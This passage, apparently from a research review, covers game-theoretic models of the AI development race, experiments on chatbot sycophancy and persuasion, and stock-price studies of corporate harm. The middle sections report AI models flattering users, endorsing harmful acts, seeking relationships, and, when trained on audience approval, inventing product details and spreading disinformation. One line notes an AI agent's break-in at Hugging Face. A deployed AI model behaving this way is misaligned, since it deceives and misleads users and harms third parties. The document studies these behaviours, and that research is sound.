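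The cancellation depends on what a player thinks will happen if it waits. Tan compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy now at the same level of safety, but leaves out the case in which both wait and safety improves. As Tan acknowledges, a RAND Corporation study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that they modelled the choice before a race begins, whereas players already in one expect their rivals to press ahead. Tan's result therefore holds for a company sure that a rival is about to deploy, but not for one whose restraint could cause the rival to wait.

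### What a warning shot would change

A warning shot is a serious but limited accident that could prompt companies or governments to act before a worse one. Tan predicts that a warning shot alone wouldn't slow a winner-takes-all race. The accident may convince the players that D is larger than they thought, but D doesn't affect the trigger. If each player also thinks itself safer than the other, the accident speeds up the race.

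This prediction covers only one lesson developers might draw from an accident. They might also conclude that their systems are less likely to be safe, and that probability does affect the trigger in Tan's formula. If their estimate fell from 80% to 50%, the trigger in the example would rise from $125 billion to $200 billion, because deployment would be less likely to win the prize. The players would wait longer, but the range in which they deploy at a loss would become even wider.

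According to Tan, a warning shot would do more if it led governments to change the payoffs. They could require a developer to post a deposit that it forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. This cost falls on the leader alone, so it doesn't cancel. The deposit would have to equal 2D, or $2 trillion in the example, to make the leader wait until deployment is worthwhile for both players together. Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral against a global catastrophe, so the judgment-proof problem returns. A smaller deposit would still help. By Tan's formula, a $400 billion deposit would raise the trigger from $125 billion to $225 billion.

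Governments could also arrange for the winner to share the prize. Guaranteeing the follower 40% would raise the trigger to $625 billion, the same level as the impossible $2 trillion deposit would. This result is also relevant to the objection that being first may not be worth much, because if the follower would keep a large share anyway, much of the pressure in Tan's model disappears without government action.

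### When companies can learn from each other's failures

In Tan's model, the game ends when someone deploys. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies over two periods. Each can deploy in the first period, or test its system privately and decide in the second whether to deploy. Deployment reveals whether a system is safe, and its owner can withdraw an unsafe one before it does more harm. Private tests reveal less than deployment does. The two systems tend to share faults because the companies build them with similar methods. A company that deploys first gets a larger share of the market.

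Competition can then lead companies to deploy too early or too late. If tests are very accurate, early deployment teaches the companies little, and they would earn more together if both waited. Each may still deploy early for fear of losing market share. If tests are poor and the systems are very similar, the companies would earn more together if both deployed early and learned from the results. But each would rather learn from the other's early deployment, so one or both may wait.

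Greater danger can therefore restrain companies in this model. As the chance that a system is unsafe rises, the outcome shifts from a "race to the bottom" to too little early deployment. When the chance is high enough, no company deploys early, which is also what the companies would choose jointly. The harm doesn't cancel out as it does in Tan's model, because each company is liable for its own system and can avoid that liability by waiting. A warning shot is also useful here, because one company can learn about the risk in its own system from the other's failure. This holds only if the accident is reversible, and an AI system's escape from human control might not be.

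Choi and colleagues also work out how much liability a company should bear. For a monopolist, private and public interests agree when

(harm to society − liability) / liability = consumer surplus / profit

If consumer surplus, the value customers gain beyond the price they pay, is four times the company's profit, the company should pay for a fifth of the harm. Making it pay for all of the harm would make it too cautious, because it receives only a fifth of the benefit. In Ball's example, a company can pay $400 billion of a $5 trillion harm, so the unpaid harm is 11.5 times what it can pay. It would be cautious enough only if consumer surplus were at least 11.5 times its profit. With two competitors, the advantage of being first can still make each deploy too early, even if liability is set correctly.

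The size of that advantage is disputed. Choi and colleagues expect it to come from user data that improve the product, AI that helps build better AI, and customers who find it costly to switch. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* argues that the benefits of racing may be overestimated. A smaller prize would weaken the race models without overturning all of their results. In the invented example, halving the prize lowers the chance of catastrophe with ten firms from 36% to 29%. But AGI's arrival then leaves the firms worse off once there are more than three of them, rather than more than four, because the prize is smaller and a catastrophe would harm them just as much.

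### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced. If they are right, an agreement to hold back needs enforcement. The post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* disputes this description, which it traces to writers such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful".

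The answer depends on how dangerous AGI is. As an invented example, suppose that winning with a safe system is worth $500 billion, losing to one costs $500 billion, and a catastrophe costs each side $2 trillion. If both sides build, each has an even chance of winning. One side's expected payoffs, in billions of dollars, are then:

| What the rival does | Build, 10% risk | Hold back, 10% risk | Build, 30% risk | Hold back, 30% risk |
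|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 250 | 0 | −250 | 0 |
| Builds | −200 | −650 | −600 | −950 |

At a 10% risk, building is better in both rows, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 30%, building is better only if the rival builds too, which makes the game a stag hunt. Each side would then want to keep an agreement to hold back, as long as it was confident that the other would too. The game changes from the first kind to the second at a 20% risk in this example, and at a lower risk if the catastrophe would do more harm. Tan's result concerns only the bottom row, where the rival builds whatever happens.

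Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found the same division in *Racing to Ruin*, which models two companies that choose when to permanently stop development. When the danger is high relative to the profit from further progress, each company wants to stop if and only if the other does. Their example is an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

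Whether such companies stop depends on how quickly each learns that the other has stopped, and on how much they trust each other. If they learn at once, every equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither company can gain by changing alone) ends development at a limited level, as long as the danger eventually outweighs the profit from continuing. If they learn slowly, both may race until disaster. When each company strongly suspects that its rival would never stop, racing to disaster is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels of trust, learning faster can do harm, because each company is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

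### A race with no finish line

Companies may also be able to pause and restart, and the AI race may never produce a winner. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can freely change their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This risk can grow as the company gets further ahead of safety research.

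Suppose that two AI companies' profits grow by 5% a year when both develop at top speed, and that safety advances at 40% of that speed. If both slow down to match safety, their profits grow by 2% a year and they face no risk of disaster. Slowing down lowers their growth by 3 percentage points, so both are better off doing it if racing carries a constant disaster risk of more than 3% a year. Either company may still race, because pulling ahead also takes business from its rival.

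Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, the companies race. At intermediate risk, they may race or show restraint, depending on what each expects of the other. At high risk, restraint is an equilibrium, but racing at full speed forever no longer is. Tan's claim that a larger catastrophe can't slow the race therefore doesn't carry over to this setting, where racing puts a company's own future profits at risk and each company can respond if its rival speeds up. Secrecy weakens this restraint, because a company that can develop a system privately for some time before deployment can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

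In this model, companies show restraint only because a disaster would end their profits. The risk of a disaster that also killed a million bystanders would therefore slow them no more than the risk of one that only closed the industry.

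## Experiments on what users and audiences reward

In the economic models, customers who learn that a product is bad stop buying it or pay less for it. This corrects harm only if customers dislike the harmful product. Experiments with chatbots suggest that they sometimes don't. The best-studied case is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users without good reason. A flattering answer can mislead the user and hurt someone the user has quarrelled with, and the user may still prefer it to an honest one.

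### How people rate a chatbot that takes their side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often chatbots side with the user. They tested 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, on about 3,000 requests for personal advice and more than 6,000 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as lying about having sent documents. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, choosing only posts where the top comment said the poster had.

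The study measured the share of answers that endorsed the user's action, out of all answers that clearly took a side. Human advisers endorsed the user's action in 39% of the advice requests, and the models' average was 47 percentage points higher. The models sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit disputes and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. The paper's headline claim is that models affirm users 50% more than humans do. This also appears to be a gap in percentage points, because the Reddit posts were selected so that the human rate was zero. The tests ran from March to August 2025, so the rates are for models that are now old.

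Two experiments then looked at the effect on people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the other, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed either to approve of the user's actions or to disapprove. The flattering chatbot changed the average ratings as follows:

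| Rating, compared with the critical chatbot | Imagined dispute | Real dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

In the real disputes, participants' belief that they were right rose by about one point on a seven-point scale, and their willingness to repair the conflict fell by half a point.

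The journal version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written theirs. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but flattery shifted their judgement about as much when they thought the reply came from an AI. Labelling answers as AI-generated would therefore probably not protect anyone. The journal version also reports on messages that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. After a critical reply, 75% of the messages contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after a flattering reply.

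These comparisons exaggerate the appeal of flattery in one respect. In the live chats, the critical chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. People unsurprisingly preferred approval to that, and some may have rated the critical chatbot lower for being unfair. Nobody else had judged who was right in the real disputes, so the critical chatbot may also have made some people willing to apologise for things that weren't their fault. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often read neutral answers as approval.

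*Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes an exchange in *Science* about using online comments as the human baseline. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected that these comments may not resemble real social life, where people flatter each other too. Cheng and her co-authors replied that people with no stake in a dispute are one sensible standard for advice, and that their results held when they used paid online raters instead. The objection affects how sycophantic the models look compared with humans. It matters less for incentives, because chatbots compete with other chatbots, and the experiments compared one chatbot with another.

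Cheng and colleagues found that after a short session people said they would rather return to a chatbot that agreed with them. The researchers infer from their results that developers have little reason to curb sycophancy and that market forces alone are unlikely to do it. The experiments only partly support that inference, because no participant paid for a subscription or cancelled one, and a 13% higher rating doesn't mean 13% more customers. Developers also sell to people who want working code or correct tax advice, and those customers may lose money if the model agrees with their mistakes.

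### What several weeks of use change

Reputation can still work if customers are fooled at first and learn later. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens with flattery. The team also included Cheng and Lee, and it fixed the main weakness of their earlier experiment by adding a neutral chatbot. To produce its replies, the researchers had GPT-4o write an answer and then used a second pass to remove any approving language.

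The researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. Many of the suggested topics involved doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so that uncritical approval could do some damage.

People did not turn against the flattering chatbot over three weeks of use. They found its conversations more helpful than users of the other chatbots found theirs, felt better after them, and felt increasingly understood. But they became less satisfied with their interactions with other people than users of the neutral chatbot did (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory, so the finding needs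 to be replicated.

If the effect is real, users would also struggle to connect the harm with its cause. Someone who has come to find friends slightly less satisfying is more likely to blame the friends than the chatbot. Even a company's own customers can therefore be unlikely to notice a harm or trace it to the product.

Some of the difference in Cheng and colleagues' earlier experiments may have come from the critical chatbot making people more apologetic. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. A single conversation with the flattering chatbot didn't make people blame the other person in a conflict more or consider that person's perspective less, though these are not the same outcomes that Cheng and colleagues measured.

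People still preferred the flattering chatbot in the fairer comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people talk briefly with all three chatbots, without labels, and choose one to continue with. The flattering chatbot won 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Still, nearly half chose one of the other two chatbots, and a developer could try to earn money by serving them.

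In the three-week study, dropping out was the closest thing to cancelling a subscription, and the drop-out rate didn't differ significantly between the three chatbots. This is weak evidence about real customers because participants received a bonus for finishing.

People may keep using an AI product even as they enjoy it less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports four-week trials with 3,534 people, using models adjusted to seek a relationship with the user to different degrees. Relationship-seeking models appealed to users immediately, but that appeal declined over time, while users' attachment and their intention to seek AI companionship in future grew. The researchers found no discernible benefit to users' psychological or social health. A company that charges by the month earns money when users want to come back,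 even if they enjoy the product less than before. But moderately relationship-seeking models did best on both enjoyment and attachment, so demand does set some limit on this behavior.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences* (2026) found in experiments that a single conversation in which people shared their emotions with an AI made them more likely to choose an AI over a human for another such conversation. The researchers asked about this choice immediately afterwards, so the shift may have been temporary.

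### Why users may not notice

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that an agreeable chatbot can mislead even a user who reasons perfectly well and does not want praise. This happens when the chatbot chooses examples that fit what the user already believes and the user treats them as independent evidence.

Suppose someone sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and thinks the rule behind them is equally likely to be "even numbers rising by two" or just "even numbers". They tell a chatbot the narrower guess, and it offers 8, 10, 12 as another example. If such an example would turn up ten times as often under the narrow rule as under the broad one, a rational user's confidence in the narrow rule rises from 50% to 91%. But the chatbot picked the example because of the guess, so the example isn't evidence for either rule. Batista and Griffiths prove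 that across many such users, the share who hold each belief stays the same on average, while each user becomes surer of their own.

The researchers tested this with 557 people and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, using the same puzzle over three rounds. The true rule was that all three numbers are even. When the chatbot showed randomly chosen sequences that obeyed the rule, 29.5% of participants found it, compared with 5.9% when the chatbot behaved as it ordinarily does. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one explicitly told to be sycophantic. Users who are wrong but feel well informed have no reason to complain.

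People may also be more likely to leave when a chatbot doesn't confirm their guesses. Among participants who saw random sequences, 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose chatbot deliberately confirmed their guesses. Batista and Griffiths didn't set out to study this, and random sequences may just have been more frustrating. The stakes in the puzzle were also very low. Someone who bases a business plan on the same kind of agreement will eventually learn from customers whether the plan works, though perhaps too late to save the business.

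Some users notice when ChatGPT flatters them. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*. One user deliberately proposed weak ideas for a start-up and found that ChatGPT supported them all. Others put the same request to Claude or Gemini, or asked a question in two ways and got contradictory answers. The researchers found the posts by searching for words related to flattery, so the sample can't show how common such users are.

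Users who notice flattery don't necessarily penalize the developer for it. Many of these users wrote instructions telling the chatbot to be more critical. This may improve the answers they get, but they remain customers, and the chatbot goes on flattering everyone else. Noshin and colleagues also found that some people wanted the affirmation and described it as helpful, including some who were isolated or dealing with trauma. A less agreeable model might be a worse product for them, so it would be a mistake to count every instance of flattery as a harm that the market has failed to correct.

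### From users' ratings to the next model

Users' approval can change a model without first affecting the developer's revenue. Developers commonly train models to produce answers that people rate highly, so the models produce more of whatever raters like.

For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on ratings of chatbot answers that an earlier project had collected from 1,500 people. Two years after that project, they brought back 530 of the participants, from 52 countries, to talk with trained and untrained versions of the model without knowing which was which. The participants preferred the trained versions, which were also more sycophantic, more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, and wordier.

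Ratings from everyday use show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that rated conversations the researchers had flagged as potentially disempowering, for example because they might distort a user's beliefs, had a higher share of thumbs-up than rated conversations overall. This was true in every category. Users who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and they usually give the rating before they have acted on the advice. A developer that trained on these ratings would still be rewarding the model for such conversations.

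Developers don't have to train on raw approval, however. They can weight ratings differently or collect them later, and public criticism can outweigh them, as when OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025. The experiments establish the direction of this one signal's influence, but its strength depends on how each company uses the ratings.

### Training models to win over an audience

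Sellers, politicians and influencers can also use an AI model to win over other people. Their earnings then depend on the audience's approval, and the audience may bear the harm. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied how learning from that approval affects a model. They had two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news articles.

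El and Zou simulated the audience with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different biographies, who each gave their thoughts and picked a favourite. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that the majority preferred. In a second version, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. The trained models then wrote messages about new items, and GPT-4o checked these for five kinds of harmful content. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

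The paper's abstract gives the increases in relative terms, including 188.6% more disinformation on social media. The absolute rates look less dramatic, and one of them fell. These are the results for text feedback:

| Share of messages with harmful content | Qwen, before → after | Relative change | Llama, before → after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% → 1.27% | +40% | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14% |
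| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% → 7.23% | +27% | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69% → 29.87% | +12% | 23.02% → 24.97% | +8% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% | +189% | 7.78% → 5.53% | −29% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60% → 1.86% | +16% | 0.98% → 1.37% | +40% |

The sales result is fragile. Each rate comes from pitches for 1,024 products, so the increase amounts to three or four more misleading pitches for each model. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times and averaged the results. For Llama, two of the three readings were 2.54% both before and after training, and the third rose from 1.76% to 2.73%. A checker that wrongly flagged one honest pitch in a hundred would produce as many flags as Qwen's pitches received before training. El and Zou compared the checker with human judgement on 20 examples of each kind of content,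 which is too few to rule out that error rate.

The data also don't show that a model must deceive to win. Qwen's pitches became more misleading under text feedback but beat the untrained model's only 50.5% of the time, which is almost no advantage. Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. El and Zou repeated the experiments with a second simulated audience, whose members were described by age, income and similar traits instead of by biographies. Misrepresentation rose again, by 18% on average, and so did populist rhetoric, by 19%. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The increase in populist rhetoric is the most consistent result, but whether to count it as harm is partly a political judgement.

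El and Zou checked one result with real people. Shown pairs of product descriptions, participants preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This confirms that the model had become more persuasive to humans, but not that they would have preferred the false descriptions had they known the facts. Kirk and colleagues also compared simulated people with real ones, by having GPT-4o play each of their participants. The simulated people ranked the models in roughly the same order as the real ones, but they reproduced individual judgements poorly and talked about different things.

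A simulated customer also never receives the product. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. A real buyer who found a different material might return the case and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could penalise fabrications, but their set-up rewards only the first impression and leaves out the lost future sales on which the reputation models depend. It therefore shows the effects of competition for attention without later consequences. This omission matters most for the sales task, because a reader of a false news post or a voter who believes a false campaign claim may never find out, and has nothing to return.

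The models went through their training data only once. More training might make the deception worse, or the rate of deception might level off. Results from two small models also don't show how larger ones with more safety training would behave. Developers can also restrict what their customers train models to do. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the system rejected the job because it involved election content. They report no comparable restriction for sales or social media.

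### Who pays to avoid harm

Users have the most reason to penalise faults that they can see and that hurt them. If an AI assistant deletes a customer's files, the customer will probably stop using it, even if no regulator intervenes. Users don't penalise flattery in the same way, because they enjoy it and rarely see the damage it does. Buyers can't penalise a misleading advertisement until they discover the truth.

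People put a price on harms to themselves when someone points them out. Jennifer Zou of the company Profound surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026). Each made six choices between hypothetical plans that differed in price, human review of conversations, use of conversations to train models, and sponsored content in answers. Users valued avoiding human review most, at $11.20 a month, and valued such protections more for sensitive tasks. They did not actually pay, so the true figure may be lower.

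Participants in the experiment also learned exactly what each plan did with their data. Outside the experiment, almost everyone in the survey was concerned about privacy, but those who acted on the concern differed from those who didn't in how much they knew. Disclosing hidden harms could therefore lead customers to penalise some of them. Disclosure would do less to discourage flattery, which many people chose after trying the alternatives.

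The plans didn't differ in how much they might harm other people, so the $11.20 doesn't measure what users would pay to protect strangers. Bartling, Weber and Yao studied that question in laboratory markets for ordinary goods in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015). Participants traded a product whose cheaper version imposed a loss on an uninvolved third person. Many buyers and sellers in Switzerland kept choosing the harmless version, and buyers paid extra for it, even when more sellers competed. Participants in China traded the harmful version more often, although the two groups showed similar concern for others outside the market. In both countries, people showed less concern for the third person when buying in a market than when making a comparable choice individually.

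Concern for strangers can therefore affect prices, which could not happen in the reputation models, where customers are purely self-interested. But acting on that concern was easy in the laboratory, because the loss was certain and buyers knew which version caused it. A subscriber to an AI service would have to judge how much a safeguard lowers the chance that someone else misuses the model.

Even a well-informed and generous minority may not prevent much harm. Suppose an image generator has 1,000 subscribers paying $20 a month, and a safeguard against making sexual images of real people costs $3 a month per subscriber. A quarter of the subscribers would pay $5 more for the safeguard, and the rest would pay nothing extra. The developer earns most by offering a $25 plan with the safeguard and a $20 plan without it, which brings in an extra $2 a month from each of the 250 subscribers who choose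 the safeguard. This would protect a quarter of the victims if every subscriber were equally likely to cause harm, but a subscriber who wants a sexual image of a classmate will choose the plan without the safeguard, so the safeguard may protect almost nobody. Putting it on every account would protect the classmate, but would cost the developer $3,000 a month if the price stayed at $20.

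## Stock-price studies of corporate harm

In laboratory experiments, some buyers pay extra to spare a stranger a loss, but the stakes are small. Economists have used share prices to estimate how much real companies lose when they harm customers, investors or strangers, and the loss depends heavily on who the victims are.

### How an event study works

An event study works because a share is a claim on future profits. Investors who expect fines or lost customers will pay less for the share as soon as they hear the news, perhaps years before the company pays anything. Researchers usually proceed as follows:

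1. They find the day on which the news first became public.
2. They measure how the company's shares moved with the market during an earlier period, which the news could not have affected.
3. They work out what return the market's movements would predict for the days around the news.
4. They subtract the predicted return from the actual one, which leaves the abnormal return, and add up the abnormal returns over the chosen days.
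5. They repeat this for many companies and test whether the average differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

In the simplest version, the calculation for one day is

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β measures how strongly the share follows the market. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, with an α of zero and a β of 1.2. On a day of bad news, the market falls by 1% and the company's shares fall by 3%. The market's fall accounts for 1.2 percentage points of that drop, so the abnormal return is −1.8%, and the news appears to have cost the company $1.8 billion.

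One company's result means little by itself, because share prices also move for reasons unrelated to the market or the news. If this company's abnormal return typically differs from zero by 2 percentage points on an ordinary day, a fall of 1.8% is unremarkable. Chance would typically move the average over 100 unrelated events at similar companies by only about 0.2 points, so an average fall of 1.8% would be very hard to attribute to chance.

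Researchers have to compromise on how many days of price changes to measure. A one-day window misses price reactions to news that leaked early or that investors took time to understand, while a month-long window also includes reactions to earnings reports, interest-rate decisions and many other events.

AI news also complicates the comparison with the market. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) explains that news about one company can change what investors expect of related industries, so researchers' benchmark index may already contain the reaction they want to measure. If an accident lowers a developer's shares by 5% and those of other AI companies by 3%, a comparison with an AI index gives an abnormal return of about −2%, although the news caused the whole 5% fall. If customers instead moved to the developer's rivals and the rivals' shares rose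 by 3%, the same comparison would give −8%.

### Dividing the loss

A fall in value is not the same thing as a reputational loss. Investors also subtract the fines and damages they expect the company to pay. And if the company had deceived them about its finances, its shares were too expensive to begin with, so part of the fall only returns the price to where it should have been. This gives

loss in value = legal penalty + correction of earlier overpricing + reputational loss

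Jonathan Karpoff, a finance professor at the University of Washington, illustrates the division with Xerox, which had misstated its accounts:

| Part of the loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total fall in Xerox's value | $5.0 billion |
| Legal penalty | $0.523 billion |
| Correction of earlier overpricing | $1.139 billion |
| Reputational loss (what remains) | about $3.34 billion |

Karpoff gives the overpricing as $1.039 billion, but the two market values he compares, $16.864 billion and $15.725 billion, differ by $1.139 billion. The error hardly affects the conclusion that Xerox's reputational loss was more than six times its legal penalty.

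The same has been true of companies other than Xerox. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) separated out the part of the fall in share price that corrected earlier overpricing, to avoid exaggerating the damage to reputation. They still found that companies caught misstating their finances lost over 7.5 times as much through damaged reputation as through legal penalties.

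The same correction would matter for an AI developer that had exaggerated how well its models worked. Some of the fall in its stock price after the truth came out would be a return to a realistic price, not a penalty for harming anyone.

Researchers calculate reputational loss as a remainder, so it includes any error in the other two parts. It also includes costs that have little to do with reputation in the everyday sense. Suppose a developer has been earning an extra $200 million a year by releasing models without thorough tests, and a scandal forces it to start testing. Investors will mark down its shares for the lost $200 million a year even if every customer stays. That markdown is a real cost of getting caught, but it doesn't mean that anyone has lost trust in the company.

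### When the victims are strangers

Investors who bought Xerox shares relying on false accounts were its counterparties. Once they, lenders and customers learned that the company's statements were unreliable, they could demand better terms. Someone who lives downstream of a leaking factory usually has no such power.

In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo studied British financial companies whose regulators announced nothing until they imposed a penalty, so investors learned about the misconduct and the fine at the same time. Reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines. But these losses followed misconduct that harmed customers or investors, and the researchers found none when the victims were third parties, such as market participants in general.

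Pollution is the best-studied harm to strangers. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) compares the fall in value of each company that violated American environmental law with its fines, damages and clean-up costs. According to a summary by the investment firm Mirova, the researchers had 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, measured abnormal returns over two days around the first press report, and could document fines for 148 of the violations.

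The polluters that Karpoff and colleagues studied lost market value, but their losses were about as large as their legal penalties, and companies with larger penalties lost more. The researchers concluded that polluters are disciplined mainly by the law and little by damage to their reputations. Kari Jones and Paul Rubin reached a similar conclusion after studying 73 environmental events at electric power and oil companies and finding little sign of reputational loss.

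Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the 2005 analysis and confirmed its result. They then applied the same method to more recent violations and found smaller falls in share prices. The reputational penalty was again not significant on average, even though concern about the environment had not declined. Wehrly also worked on the original study, so the replication was not wholly independent.

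A reputational penalty may exist without being statistically significant, because two-day returns are noisy and 148 cases may be too few to detect a modest one. The contrast with fraud is still large, since a penalty several times the size of the fines, as in the studies of accounting fraud and British finance, would have been much easier to detect.

Purchase data help explain why companies lose so little reputation when they harm outsiders. Christensen, De George and colleagues found in *On Corporate Social Issues, U.S. Consumers Do Not Put Their Money Where Their Mouths Are* (2023) that consumers' response to news of irresponsible corporate behaviour was limited and depended on how visible the company was and how much coverage the news received. They add that a company may still take costly steps to win back trust, so sales figures alone understate the pressure on it.

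If AI follows the same pattern, R in the formula C = d × a × (L + R) will be small whenever a model harms someone who isn't a customer, and the developer's expected cost will depend almost entirely on L. Polluters in these studies faced established environmental law, so investors could expect a penalty when they read about a violation. The law on harm from AI is much less settled. If a model hurt someone who wasn't a customer, investors would expect only small losses from reputational damage or the courts, and the developer's share price might barely move.

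### What cyberattacks reveal about the method

Cyberattacks resemble AI failures more closely than oil spills do, and listed companies have suffered enough of them for researchers to study statistically. The comparison is imperfect because the companies in these studies were the targets of the attacks, whereas OpenAI's agent was the attacker in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, studied 776 news items about attacks on American companies from 2012 to 2022. They estimated each share's normal behaviour over 250 trading days, ending 50 days before the news. Their benchmark also allowed for the tendency of small companies' shares to move together, and likewise for shares that are cheap relative to the company's book value. The average results were:

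| Days around the news | Abnormal return | t-value |
|---|---|---|
| The day itself | −0.15% | −2.16 |
| One day before to one day after | −0.30% | −2.22 |
| Two days before to two days after | −0.36% | −1.86 |
| Five days before to five days after | −0.39% | −1.52 |
| Ten days before to ten days after | −0.19% | −0.57 |

The t-value is the average divided by the amount that chance would typically move it. Researchers usually call a result significant when the t-value is above about 2 or below about -2. By that standard, the loss is significant over one and three days but not over longer windows. Prices may have recovered, or up to four weeks of unrelated news may have hidden a small effect.

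Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's headline figure is that companies lose an average of $309 million on the day of the news. They multiplied the average loss of 0.15% by the companies' average value of $206 billion, which gives the right answer only if large and small companies lose about the same percentage. For example, if a $400 billion company loses nothing and a $12 billion company loses 0.3%, their average loss is also 0.15% and their average value is also $206 billion. Multiplying these averages again gives $309 million, but the true average loss is $18 million.

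Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, found larger percentage losses but doubted that they were real. After removing duplicates and irrelevant stories from more than 106,000 news headlines, they had 167 incidents at 73 North American companies. The companies lost an average of 0.7% to 0.9% over three days, depending on the benchmark. Most of these losses were at least close to statistically significant by the usual calculation, but none were after the researchers corrected it for two problems.

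One problem is that shares swing more widely than usual around dramatic news. If researchers judge the size of chance movements from quiet days, they will underestimate it. The other is that companies' returns may be correlated, as when a single attack worries investors in a whole industry. A hundred events that move together contain less information than a hundred separate ones. With n companies and an average correlation of ρ between them, the correction for this multiplies the margin of error by

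√(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Celeny and colleagues applied both corrections to a subset of 48 companies whose average correlation was only 0.012. Even a correlation that small makes the margin of error 25% larger. The strongest result, an average loss of 0.84%, had a t-value of −2.58 before the corrections and −1.23 after both.

The correction for correlation may be too strict here. It suits events that happen on the same day, but these incidents were spread over almost nine years, and one company's returns in 2015 have little bearing on another's in 2021. Without the correction, though, the t-value would only move from −1.23 to about −1.5, so the wider price swings around the news are enough by themselves to leave the result in doubt.

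The larger study is also vulnerable, because its t-value of −2.22 is calculated as if the 776 reactions were independent. By the formula above, an average correlation of less than 0.0004 between them would be enough to make the three-day loss statistically insignificant. Fifteen news items about a single attack would produce nearly that much correlation if they all had the same effect on share prices.

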